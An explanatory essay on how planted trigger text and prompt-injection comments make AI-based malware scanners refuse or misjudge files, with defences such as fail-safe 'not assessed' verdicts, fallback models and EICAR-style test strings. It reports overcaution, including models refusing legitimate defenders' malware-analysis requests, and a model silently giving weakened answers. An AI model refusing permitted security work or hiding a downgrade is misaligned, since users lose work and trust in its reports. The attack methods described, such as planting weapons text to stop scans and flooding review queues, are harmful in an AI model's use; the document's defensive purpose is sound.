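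By 3 December, Willison (2024) had listed six such names, from a report by Benj Edwards of Ars Technica. Several belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, including an Australian mayor who had settled with OpenAI out of court. OpenAI had apparently kept ChatGPT from repeating false claims about these people by stopping it from naming them at all. This safeguard was much cruder than a classifier that judges what a text means.

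The chat also ended when a prompt spelled the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. The name appeared in its normal order only in ChatGPT's answer, so the filter must have been checking the output, though it may also have checked the prompt.

In *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, Edwards warned that someone could stop ChatGPT from processing a website by adding a forbidden name to it. If the filter checked only the output, this would have worked only when ChatGPT repeated the name. Willison notes that the problem affected only the consumer apps, so malware scanners built on OpenAI's API would have been safe either way.

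The article also gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a student named David Mayer. Many people share the name, so someone was bound to set off the filter.

### OpenClaw, HERMES.md and a $200 charge

The OpenClaw label that disconnected a Claude Code user in spring 2026 was one of at least two pieces of text with such effects. In late April, users learned that the file name HERMES.md in a project's change history could move requests from their subscription to extra usage, which Anthropic bills separately. Hermes is an agent program similar to OpenClaw. The charge that caused the most anger was $200, and Anthropic's support service at first said it could not compensate users for this kind of billing error.

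After the complaint spread, Thariq (trq_), a member of the Claude Code team, promised everyone affected a full refund and credits worth a month's subscription. Another commenter quoted Anthropic as attributing the problem to "a bug with the 3rd party harness detection" and the way Claude Code adds a project's status to its prompt. A harness is the program that runs a model as an agent. Claude Code had evidently copied the file name from the project's history into the prompt, and Anthropic's system treated that name as a sign that the customer was using another company's harness.

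That explanation would fit the OpenClaw label too, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have addressed the label separately. It is also unclear whether the check only matched text. On 6 April, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had said that an overactive abuse classifier probably caused an earlier block on OpenClaw.

The check had a commercial purpose, whatever its mechanism. A subscription has a flat price, and an agent that works all day can use far more computing power than a person. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported on 14 May that Anthropic was bringing back support for OpenClaw and similar tools on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit to pay for them. The check still had the same weakness as a safety filter, because it couldn't identify who had written the text or why. One user who tried the label got an "invalid_request_error" with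 a message about running out of extra usage. An automated tool would have treated this as a billing problem, because nothing in the error linked it to the project's history.

The effect was hard to reproduce. In *I tried to reproduce the OpenClaw case in Claude Code*, Torchia withdrew his earlier claim that Claude Code blocked any project that mentioned OpenClaw. On 1 May he put eight variants of the word into a test project's history, and Claude Code worked normally with all of them. But he didn't test the full label from the original report, and Anthropic may already have changed the check by then. His result shows only that the word alone wasn't enough to trigger a block on that version.

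### What secrecy buys the vendor

Keeping a classifier's parameters private makes optimised triggers harder to find. An attacker with only query access also has to send many requests. The black-box search by Zhang and colleagues produced 30 variants a round and tested each on 20 harmless prompts, using about 600 requests per round. Fifty rounds would take about 30,000 requests, many of them flagged as unsafe. A vendor that watches for this pattern could suspend the account long before the search finished, although an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts.

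Secrecy gives much less protection against policy-triggering text. AI companies publish which subjects they block, and an attacker can test whether a paragraph stops a particular model by sending it once. A vendor could hide that its filter had fired, but honest customers then couldn't tell a refusal from an ordinary empty answer, and their scanners would miss more malware.

Secrecy also keeps customers from protecting themselves. Once Anthropic's test string was public, attackers could plant it, but developers could also remove it from web pages before Claude read them. Customers didn't know to look for HERMES.md until somebody traced an unexpected bill to that file name.

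## What can the builder of an AI scanner do about it?

The builder can't stop a vendor's filter from firing, but can make sure the scanner never records a refusal as a pass. This rule keeps unread malware out, but it sends more files to human reviewers. Other measures reduce refusals or get an answer from another source.

### Before the model reads the file

The easiest measure is a filter that replaces known trigger strings before the file reaches the model. It works well against a string that never varies, such as Anthropic's published test string, and against copied text. FRUITSHELL's comment appeared unchanged in nine other scripts, so one filter entry would have covered all ten. But the filter misses a newly written paragraph about weapons, and it may miss an old one with a few words changed.

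A trigger-string filter should replace the string and leave the rest of the file unchanged. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) examined 12 open-source AI tools that look for security flaws in code. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, ignores all changes to a file if any line contains "@generated", a label for code that a program wrote. Anyone can hide a whole file by adding the label, and a filter that discarded whole files would have the same weakness.

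Stripping all comments would remove the weapons text in Hades and GuardBreaker. *ALIBI* rejects this approach because earlier research found that comments help models detect flaws. It tests two compromises against comments that falsely call code safe. In the first, the detector analyzes the code without comments in a separate request, then compares that analysis with the full file. In the second, another language model removes any comment whose claims the visible code can't confirm. Both helped substantially, and the second gave the strongest protection on all four detectors tested.

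*ALIBI* doesn't cover text meant to cause a refusal, but the first compromise should help with it, because a classifier can't be triggered by a comment it never receives. If the model accepts the stripped file but refuses the full one, the comments probably caused the refusal. The second compromise is less suitable, because the model that sorts the comments has to read them and may refuse. Both compromises require at least one extra request per file, and removing comments leaves any trigger text in variable names or compiled programs.

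Other checks need no model. Cohen lists three signs that gave away his Shai-Hulud sample:

- an installation script in a package that should have contained only type definitions, which don't run
- a command that decoded a scrambled string and ran it
- an unexplained dependency on Bun.

A sandbox is slower, and some malware detects it. Static engines can also miss new malware, as they did with macOS.Gaslight. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples of malware that involved AI. Only 12 appeared on computers protected by the company's main security product, and the company says its products blocked every attempted delivery to a customer. This is encouraging, but the vendor is describing its own products, and few of the samples may have contained trigger text.

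Comments can also suppress warnings from conventional tools. Semgrep, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns, ignores any line marked "nosemgrep" so that programmers can dismiss false alarms. Evron found that Cisco's ai-deep-sast, which runs Semgrep, follows these markers and doesn't report what they hid. Semgrep has an option to ignore the markers, and a scanner that reads strangers' code should use it.

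### While the model reads it

Cohen and Fetterman both advise builders to have the model treat a file's text as evidence, never as instructions. The scanner puts the file between markers and tells the model that everything inside is material to examine. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them, as Gaslight's author tried to do. One of the tools Evron maintains, raptor, adds a single-use value to its markers so that an attacker can't prepare a matching fake.

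Marking the file helps against persuasion, but not reliably. In *ALIBI*, telling detectors to distrust comments gave little protection and sometimes made the attack more successful. Those detectors used small or older models, but newer models can also be persuaded. Evron ran the RepoAudit tool with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on code containing a real flaw and a comment that called it safe. One of the three reports left the flaw out.

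The markers may have no effect on a safety classifier, because the weapons text is still in the input it scores. A classifier that uses context might be able to recognize a malware analysis from the markers. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The builder can at least limit a refusal to one file by sending each file in its own request. In a shared conversation, a refusal carries over to the next file. For agents, TomWikiAssist suggests also having one process fetch outside material and another do the reasoning. In a scanner, one model call could read a single file and return a few fixed fields, such as a verdict and the names of suspicious functions. A separate process would then combine the results. The fields need to be narrow because a free-form summary might quote the weapons text and set off the filter again in the second process.

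Ordinary code should decide which conventional checks run, so that they still run when the model refuses. A model that reads files separately may miss malware spread across several of them. A second pass that reads related files together would help, but only after each file has got through the first pass.

### When no verdict comes back

Three of the tools in Evron's study treat a reply in the wrong format as finding no vulnerability. One of them accepts a finding only if the reply starts with "TRUE", so "I can't help with this" counts as a no. A safer scanner requires an explicit verdict before it records anything as clean:

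```
if the response is complete and states a verdict:
    record that verdict
otherwise:
    record "not assessed" and hold the file
```

This covers classifier stops, written refusals, errors and unfinished answers without having to recognize each one. Evron connects it to the fail-safe default, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. He applies the principle to scan results to mean that a failure should not be reported as a pass.

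The people who rely on the report also need to see the "not assessed" label. Evron counts a skipped file as disclosed only if the report names it or gives a count that can be tied to it. A line in a log isn't enough, because most readers never open the log. The same standard applies to files that the scanner itself leaves out. Evron made one file that six of the tools dropped before its code reached their model, and five of the six gave no notice.

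The scanner should also not cache refusals. By default, raptor reuses a saved verdict indefinitely if the request to the model is the same. A scanner that worked this way and saved a refusal as "clean" would repeat the mistake every time it scanned the file.

Counting refusals can reveal an attack, but counting them by policy area is more informative than looking at the total. Scale Labs found that models refused 34.3% of malware-analysis requests from genuine defenders, so a single refusal is weak evidence of an attack. In the earlier worked example, the attack raised total daily refusals only from about 50 to 58. If only two of those 50 had been for biology, eight more would have raised the biology count from two to ten. A scanner that checks bioinformatics packages would need a higher baseline for biology refusals, because harmless files in those packages also discuss biology.

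Planted text is itself suspicious, because ordinary programs have little reason to contain a request for nuclear weapon instructions in a comment. Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable, since a model has to be able to read it, and his team searches for it to find new malware. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that defenders can also interpret a guardrail's reaction and act on it.

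Harmless files can also contain trigger strings. Security reports quote them, LangChain's tests contain one, and some programmers added Anthropic's test string to keep AI tools away from their work. Automatic rejection would also let an attacker get someone else's project blocked by slipping a paragraph of trigger text into it. Planted text therefore justifies holding a file and examining it first, but it isn't proof of malware.

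### Sending the file to another model

A fallback model is a second model that receives a request after the first refuses it. Anthropic included one when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user. The same happened with suspected distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and reported that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

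Scanners usually call the model through the API, where the fallback is off until the developer sets it up. The developer can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose one based on the subject of the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, biology and chemistry requests to Fable now go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8.

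With a fallback model, trigger text may no longer stop the analysis, but an attacker can use it to have the file analyzed by a weaker model. A fallback is probably still worth using against malware as conspicuous as Hades. Opus 4.6, which is older than either fallback, recognized planted weapons text in the spring tests and kept working. But the stronger model might be the only one able to find well-hidden malware. An attacker could also add a second text to get the weaker model to classify the file as safe.

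After a conversation falls back to a weaker model, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour. If a scanner reads many files in one conversation, a single planted comment could send all the later files to the weaker model. Scanning each file in a separate conversation should avoid this.

If the scanner streams its answers, the fallback model continues from the text the first model had already written, so a correct but unfinished diagnosis, like those Cohen saw disappear, might be kept. If it doesn't stream them, the fallback model starts again without the earlier text.

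A fallback can also fail to produce an answer. The second model has its own filters, which may also block the request, and if it has reached its rate limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal. Requests that seem to ask for the model's private reasoning have no recommended fallback. Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't work for batched requests. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's tool for testing models, says the tool ignores the fallback setting when Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. So the scanner still needs its "not assessed" label for requests that get no answer.

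| Fallback | Could the same text stop it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another Claude model | Yes, because it has filters from the same company | Usually weaker than the first model |
| Another vendor's model | Yes, but its filter may judge the text differently | A second company receives the file |
| A locally run model | No vendor filter, though the model itself may refuse | Usually less capable, and the company needs its own hardware |

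Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted substitutes for Fable 5.1, and only Sonnet 5 for Sonnet 5.5. A developer who wants to fall back to another company's model has to write code to retry the request or use a service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the service tries the next model on the customer's list after a moderation refusal, a rate limit or an outage.

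Cohen's tests give some support for switching to a different vendor or a local model, because ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all read the file that stopped Claude. With a local model, no vendor can change the filter or suspend the account, but the model may be easier to fool. In *ALIBI*, false comments fooled detectors built on two small models in 97% and 91% of cases, although detectors using older OpenAI models did no better. The attackers in those tests could read the detector's reasoning and revise their comments, which a malware author usually can't do. Security companies may also be able to get approved access to a model with fewer restrictions.

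The scanner should record which model answered. If the fallback model reports malware, that is enough to block the file. If it reports the file as clean, the scanner should still require the conventional checks to pass, because the file has already set off one filter. ESET goes further, arguing that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe.

All this depends on the vendor announcing the switch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give weakened answers to some requests about developing AI models, without telling users. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and replaced this with a visible fallback. An invisible downgrade would be worse for a scanner than a refusal, because the scanner would have no sign of it to record.

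### Can attackers flood the review queue?

Yes. Suppose that every day, 500 harmless files refused for their trigger text join the earlier example's queue of 58. If the text works 80% of the time, the attacker has to submit 625. At ten minutes a file, the daily work grows from under ten hours to

$$\frac{(58 + 500) \times 10}{60} = 93 \text{ hours.}$$

Only 8 of the 558 files (1.4%) are malicious. Two reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on the queue can check 84 files a day, which was enough before the attack. Now the backlog grows by 474 files a day. After five days it stands at 2,370, and clearing it would take the two reviewers 28 working days even if no new files arrived.

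If a company scans only the packages its own programmers ask to install, an outsider can't easily add 500 files to its queue. Package registries, email filters and services that accept suspicious files from the public are much easier to flood.

These services can limit how many unassessed files each account can have. With a limit of five a day, the attacker would need 100 accounts to keep up the flood. The limit would inconvenience people who publish many legitimate security tools, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who uses a few stolen accounts to spread real malware, as happened with Hades. But the limit is meant to protect the reviewers' time, and the service still holds back the malware.

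A fallback model could also shorten the queue by reading most of the refused files. However, Anthropic counts both the refused request and the retry against the customer's rate limits. A large enough flood of refused files could use up the fallback model's limit, and every further refusal would then go to the reviewers. The builder should therefore set that limit high enough to handle an attack.

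Quick checks that don't use AI can put the most suspicious files first for review. If they flag 7 of the 8 malicious files and 5% of the 550 harmless ones, reviewers would start with about 35 files, a fifth of them malicious, and finish those in under six hours. The other 523 or so would stay on hold, including the malicious file the checks missed. An attacker could respond by adding installation scripts and scrambled data to the decoys, but that would make the decoys look more like malware and give the service better grounds to reject them.

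Reviewers can also save time by grouping files that contain the same planted text. They can reject a whole group at once and let anyone rejected by mistake appeal, but they shouldn't approve a whole group at once, because the attacker may have put one malicious file among hundreds of harmless copies.

The rule against counting refusals as passes still works when an attacker floods the scanner with decoys, but in other security work the delay itself helps the attacker. Cisco Talos warned in an August 2026 newsletter that refusals can slow or halt an investigation of an attack in progress, and that the attacker may finish during the time it takes to hand refused cases to people. A scanner's builder should also make sure files never leave the queue automatically after a deadline. Otherwise an attacker could get malware through by sending enough decoys ahead of it.

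## Should the vendor patch a known trigger?

Anthropic was right to disable its published test string, which let anyone who could put text in front of Claude stop it for free, every time. But it could have kept a test available for developers. Antivirus companies had a similar problem with their own test file, and in 2003 they narrowed the file's definition instead of withdrawing it. Policy-triggering text is a harder problem because a vendor can't remove nuclear weapons from the subjects its filter blocks.

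### The case for disabling the string

Olejnik points out that reserved strings work every time, whereas an attacker who plants weapons text has to guess which model will read it and how strict the filter will be that month. An attacker using the test string had to guess only whether the reader would be Claude. Using the string also took no skill. As TomWikiAssist notes, anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page.

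Malware authors may have lost little when the string stopped working, because Cohen found in June that weapons text stopped Claude by every route he tried. The patch probably did more against casual misuse. Many people would paste a string from a documentation page into a wiki or group chat, but fewer would post a request for a nuclear weapon there under their own account.

Anthropic could instead have left customers to filter out the string, which takes a line or two of code. But many would never have heard of it, and some who had would have filtered it from only part of the text they sent. According to a coding session published on Traces, an AI assistant called Clawdbot removed the string from the user's current message but not from earlier ones, where it would still stop Claude.

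Customers leave similar gaps when they set up fallback models. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can silently omit the fallback setting. Anthropic could protect every customer from the test string with one change on its own servers.

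That protection has a drawback, because a customer who never encounters the string may never learn that its scanner treats refusals as passes. But customers can learn this safely only by testing the string themselves before an attacker uses it.

### The case for leaving it alone

Developers need a safe test more than they did in 2025, because their software now has to handle policy areas and fallback models as well as refusals.

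A real request about biology would be an unreliable substitute for the trigger text. It would also cost money, because Anthropic charges for biology refusals, even when Claude writes nothing, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

Developers can imitate a refusal in their own tests, which is the usual reply, but only as accurately as their information allows, and Anthropic's guides give conflicting descriptions of a refusal. Bricken and colleagues write that a model refusal carries the same "refusal" stop reason as a classifier stop, while Anthropic's current page on streaming refusals lists it as ordinary text. A developer who relied on the wrong guide could pass every imitated test and still miss real refusals.

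Another argument against patching is that the fault lies in software that mishandles refusals. Frichette took this view when he called the string an integration risk, and he was right about false clean verdicts, because a scanner that counts a refusal as a pass is just as broken after the patch. But a scanner that handles refusals correctly still gets no verdict, so somebody has to read the file. The string let an attacker create that work even when the software was well built, and the builder could prevent it only by knowing about the string and filtering it out everywhere.

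Other triggers remain, including weapons text and optimised triggers, so the patch was insufficient. It was still worth making because removing the string took Anthropic very little effort.

Finally, website and project owners lost a way to turn Claude away. Aphyr used the string against spam, and a copy of the no-agents.md notice appears in a project's development instructions, found through the code search of DokuWiki, a wiki program. The string was a crude tool for this, because Claude's user saw a message that a safety filter had flagged the chat, not that the site's owner didn't want Claude there. A vendor could offer owners a documented opt-out that shows users the real reason. Owners would have to trust the vendor to respect it, and some used the string because they lacked that trust.

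Removing the string from the documentation would not have been enough without the change in how Claude's filter reacted to it. The version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* with examples for Claude Opus 4.7 already omitted the string, but copies remained on blogs, in test code and in public projects.

### How antivirus companies kept their test file

The EICAR test file is a harmless 68-character file that most antivirus companies have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. It lets users check that their antivirus program is running. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. The file is a working program for DOS, an old operating system, and prints a message identifying itself.

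*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a guide from the industry body AMTSO, explains that antivirus researchers created the file in the early 1990s. They used only characters that anyone can type so that a helpdesk worker could read it to a customer over the phone.

The original definition of the test file covered any file that began with the 68 characters. A worm writer took advantage of this by putting them at the top of Bat/Bwg.a@MM. When the worm ran, the computer reported an error at that line and then ran the malicious code below it. Many antivirus products at first identified the worm as the harmless test file. The definition also didn't explicitly exclude anything, so some products reported documents that merely contained the string somewhere in the middle.

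EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the definition on 1 May 2003. A file *F* now counts as the test file only if

$$F = s \oplus w, \qquad |F| \le 128,$$

where *s* is the 68-character string, *w* is either nothing or a run of blank characters such as spaces and line breaks, and |*F*| is the file's length in characters. At most 60 characters can follow the string, and all of them must be blank.

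The string must come at the start of the file, so nobody can turn another person's document into the test file by adding the string to the middle or end. The rules on length and blank characters leave no room for malware after the string. AMTSO says a product that follows the definition exactly nearly eliminates the risk of malware hiding behind the string.

Most products seem to respect the limit on the string's position. Abrams (1999), then at Microsoft, reported even before the change that most scanners ignored the string if other characters came first. In *mimikatz Is My New EICAR*, Stevens (2020) added it to the end of two tiny image files, and 6 of 55 scanners flagged one and 7 of 58 flagged the other. When he inserted it as a comment inside an image, 2 of 57 flagged the file. So in his tests, between 4% and 12% of scanners reacted to a string they should ignore under the definition.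 Detecting the test file is voluntary, and EICAR can't force anyone to follow the definition.

People have still found ways to misuse the string. *Throwback Thursday* (Grooten, 2018) mentions proof-of-concept attacks that added it to a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep copies of. An antivirus program that found the string there might block the whole record. Under the 2003 definition, the antivirus program shouldn't react unless the blockchain software happened to save the string in its own file.

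Withdrawing the test file would not have ended attacks of this kind, because attackers can use pieces of real viruses in the same way. *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) describes a case from 2014 in which the Bitcoin blockchain contained the signature, or byte pattern, that antivirus programs use to detect Stoned, a DOS virus. Microsoft's antivirus program mistook the blockchain file for malware and removed it.

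The researchers then derived signatures by altering parts of known malware, scanning each altered copy, and noting which changes stopped the detection. Across four commercial products, simple byte patterns could approximate 38% of the signatures they derived. In demonstrations, they used such patterns to make antivirus programs delete a user's emails, remove browser cookies and cover up password guessing. Only 8% of these signatures matched patterns that more than one product detected, so an attacker usually had to know which product the victim used. An attacker using policy-triggering text similarly needs to know which language model the victim uses in most cases.

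The EICAR string makes a scanner raise an alarm, so malware authors who add it usually draw attention to their own file. Bat/Bwg.a@MM was an exception because analysts expected that particular alarm to be harmless. Anthropic's string for Claude instead prevented an alarm, which is what malware authors want. Anthropic therefore had more reason than the antivirus companies to define its string narrowly, but the filter reacted to it almost anywhere. A rule like EICAR's would still have allowed the use that Anthropic documented.

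### Safer ways to test a refusal

The closest equivalent to EICAR's rule would be a string that works only as the entire first message of a conversation, with nothing but whitespace after it. A web page or source file containing the string among other text would have no effect. A file containing only the string might set off the filter, but it would have no room for malware. Developers could still test whether their app resets the conversation, because the string would stay in the history until the app removed it, but they could not test what happens when Claude finds trigger text in the middle of a file.

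A commenter on Aphyr's blog expected Anthropic to recognize the string only in the request and ignore it in material that Claude reads. This rule would have prevented the Wikipedia incident, in which the agent fetched the string from a talk page. It would do little for malware scanners, because they usually paste the suspect file into the same message as the developer's instructions. Anthropic's servers can distinguish that message from a web page Claude has fetched, but they can't tell which parts of the message the developer wrote.

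A request header, which is a setting that software sends separately from the text the model reads, would avoid this problem. Anthropic already uses one to switch on its automatic fallback. Developers could use a test header to request a refusal in a chosen policy area, at once or partway through an answer. Nobody could set it by editing a web page or uploading a file. But if a developer left it on by mistake, a scanner that treats refusals as passes would clear every file, so the vendor should accept the header only from test accounts.

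The vendor could also give each customer a different string that works only on that customer's requests. Anthropic already sets similar limits on its fallback credits, which reduce the cost of retrying a refused request. Bricken and colleagues explain that a credit token works for only five minutes, and only within the organization and workspace that received the refusal. Developers could plant a test string with similar limits in a file or web page and follow it through their whole system. Some strings would leak because developers sometimes publish their test code, but a leaked string would endanger only one customer, and only until it expired.

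| Design | Who could misuse it | What a developer could test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One string, recognized anywhere | Anyone whose text Claude reads | The whole system, including planted text | It stops other people's work |
| String as the entire first message | Someone who can open a conversation with it | Refusals and conversation resets | No test of planted text |
| String only in the developer's message | Anyone whose text the software pastes into that message | Refusals and conversation resets | Scanners paste suspect files there |
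| Request header | Someone who controls the software's requests | Any kind of refusal, at any point | No test of planted text |
| Key for one account | Someone who obtains the key | The whole system, including planted text | Keys leak |
| No test | Nobody | The developer's own imitation of a refusal | The imitation may be wrong |

A vendor could offer both the header for everyday tests and a short-lived account key for occasional tests of the whole system. Anthropic's current documentation describes neither.

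### Why the vendor can't just ignore quoted weapons text

A scanner's developer might ask for a simple exception that makes the filter ignore weapons requests in files under analysis, but this leads to a dilemma.

1. The filter receives a weapons request, along with a statement that the request is part of a sample to be analyzed.
2. Anyone can write that statement, so the text doesn't show whether the sender runs a scanner or wants a weapon.
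3. If the filter lets the text through, people who want forbidden help can present their request as a sample.
4. If the filter blocks the text, malware authors can plant it and stop the scan.

Vendors lean heavily towards blocking, because they consider one kind of mistake far worse than the other. Let *p* be the share of such requests that come from people seeking a weapon. Let *H* be the harm from answering one of them and *B* the harm from blocking an honest request. Blocking does less harm overall when

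$$pH > (1-p)B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If *H* is 10,000 times *B*, the filter should block even when only about one such request in 10,000 is dishonest. The ratio is invented, but Anthropic reasons similarly in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It says sophisticated bad actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so its filter has a safety margin in which it blocks requests that are very likely harmless.

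Trigger text changes this calculation, because a blocked scan can let malware through. If this risk makes *B* a hundred times as large, the filter should block only when more than about 1% of such requests are dishonest. The vendor may give *B* too little weight, because the malware harms the customer, while the vendor would take much of the blame if its model helped someone build a weapon.

Retraining can make a filter less sensitive without solving the dilemma. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, after which biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often in its tests. This helps people who ask about lab results or symptoms, but it probably helps a scanner much less, because the planted text is a request for the kind of help that the filter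 still has to block.

Another difficulty, according to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026), is that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas the company can aim an invisible one more narrowly. A narrower filter would probably react to fewer planted texts, but a scanner has to be able to detect refusals, so the safeguard must be visible.

### Judging the answer or the customer

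The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a person who calls a weapons request a sample to get it past the filter still needs the model to answer it. They gain nothing if the model only reports that the file contains a weapons request and some malware. The vendor could therefore ignore the input and judge only the output. In Cohen's tests, this might have saved the correct analyses that Claude's filter wiped, as long as the malware report didn't set off a cybersecurity filter by itself.

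A classifier that sees only the output can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. For example, a user might ask the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with cooking ingredients, and the answer would read like a recipe. Cunningham and colleagues found that coded language, metaphors and substitutions like this can get past such a classifier. Their newer classifier avoids this by reading the prompt too, but it scores the prompt before the answer starts, so planted text can stop a scan before the model has written anything.

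A vendor could reduce the risk by limiting what the model may write. Suppose a scanner's requests allow only three answers: malicious, clean or uncertain. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information. Even if English were compressed to one bit per character, extracting a 3,000-character page of instructions would take about 1,900 requests. The vendor could therefore relax the input filter for such requests with much less danger. However, someone who already had a plan for a weapon could submit it and ask whether it would work, and a one-word answer might be valuable. Reviewers would also lose the explanation that helps them check the scanner's verdict.

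Alternatively, the filter could treat weapons text as less suspicious when the developer's instructions ask for malware analysis. But any customer can write the same instructions, so relying on them without checking doesn't resolve the dilemma. Explaining the situation at length may even backfire. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that long system instructions with intricate conditions can look like an attempt to hide something. It also advises developers to leave out or rephrase sensitive content where they can, but a scanner can't do this because the attacker chooses what is in the file.

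A declaration is more credible if the vendor has verified the customer's identity and records the task on the account. The filter then relies on information that a stranger can't supply by typing. The remaining risks are that the vendor approves the wrong customer or that someone steals an approved customer's credentials, as the Hades malware tried to steal keys to AI services.

The vendor can also reduce *H* by using a fallback model that knows less about weapons and so doesn't need such a strict filter, but that model's analysis will be weaker. Anthropic says it passes Fable's biology requests to Opus 5 because Opus 5 poses less risk.

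### A trigger that protects a document's owner

Sometimes a document's owner has good reason to want an AI service to refuse to read it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes hidden markers that would stop a model from helping with ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Some newer ransomware sends the files it finds to an outside language model to identify which ones matter most to the victim. If the AI service refuses to read them, the attack stalls before it locks any files.

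An organization would place documents called canaries among its ordinary files. Each contains an identifier that readers can't see. The AI service checks incoming text for these identifiers before passing it to the model, and blocks the request or raises an alert if it finds one. The check doesn't depend on what the text means, so it avoids the ambiguity that makes text hard for safety classifiers to classify.

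To mark an existing document, the software replaces some spaces or letters with lookalikes, or inserts zero-width characters. It can also have a small language model write a new document whose word choices encode the identifier. The organization computes each identifier from a secret key, so outsiders can't make a valid one. The researchers estimate that even with ten million identifiers on file, the chance that random text matches one of them is about 3 in 10³².

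In their tests, the markers always survived copying, pasting and the standard clean-up that websites apply to text. When an attacker stripped out unusual characters, the AI-written canaries with added hidden characters still worked 97% of the time, but a poor combination of the methods reduced this to zero. In a simulated ransomware attack, both kinds of marked document made the service block the request before the malware encrypted any files.

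Attackers could avoid the markers by having another model paraphrase each document first, or by running a model on their own hardware. The scheme also requires AI companies, or a monitoring service that receives requests before they do, to check every request. Raz and colleagues accept that the scheme doesn't cover local models, partly because current AI-driven ransomware tends to use outside services so that the attacker doesn't have to put a large model on the victim's computer.

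The markers could also become trigger strings. They are meant to survive copying, so if a thief uploaded a stolen document and the service blocked it, the thief could paste its text into malware. Any scanner using the same AI service would then get a refusal. The secret key would not prevent this, because the identifier would be genuine. But the service could cancel that identifier without affecting any other document, and could tell the scanner's operator that a registered marker had caused the block. The service would also have to check who registers, or a malware author could sign up as an organization and produce as many valid markers as needed.

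## Should customers be able to remove the guardrail?

Vendors should offer to loosen their cybersecurity filters for customers who do security work, once they have checked who those customers are, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. This won't reliably stop planted weapons text from blocking a scanner, because the companies' other filters still apply to customers approved for security work.

Letting approved customers switch off the filter helps those whose legitimate work it blocks, who would otherwise have no remedy. It also makes the filter less robust, because an impostor who gets approved or a thief who steals an approved account can switch it off too.

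Suppose a share *p* of applicants would misuse the model, and the vendor approves a share *a* of the honest applicants and *b* of the dishonest ones. The dishonest share among approved customers is then

$$p' = \frac{pb}{pb + (1-p)a}.$$

In the earlier example, answering a dishonest request did 10,000 times as much harm as blocking an honest one, so the filter had to block if more than about one request in 10,000 was dishonest. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is dishonest, the vendor approves 80% of honest applicants and 5% of dishonest ones, and every account sends the same number of requests. About one approved customer in 16,000 would then be dishonest, so loosening the filter for this group would do less harm than keeping it. But if thieves take over one approved account in every 10,000, the dishonest share rises to about one in 6,000, and the filter should stay on. These numbers are invented,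 but the example illustrates why securing approved accounts matters as much as vetting applicants.

### What mistaken refusals cost defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

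| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama at 6.6%. These figures include advice to consult a professional and answers too vague to use, so outright refusals were less common. They also probably reflect what the models had learned to decline, and may be weak evidence about the separate classifiers that vendors use now.

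Telling models that the work was authorized didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such statements as signs of a jailbreak, because people use them in jailbreaks. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to leave out the claim of authorization, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may have come from asking again, since a model can answer the same request differently the second time.

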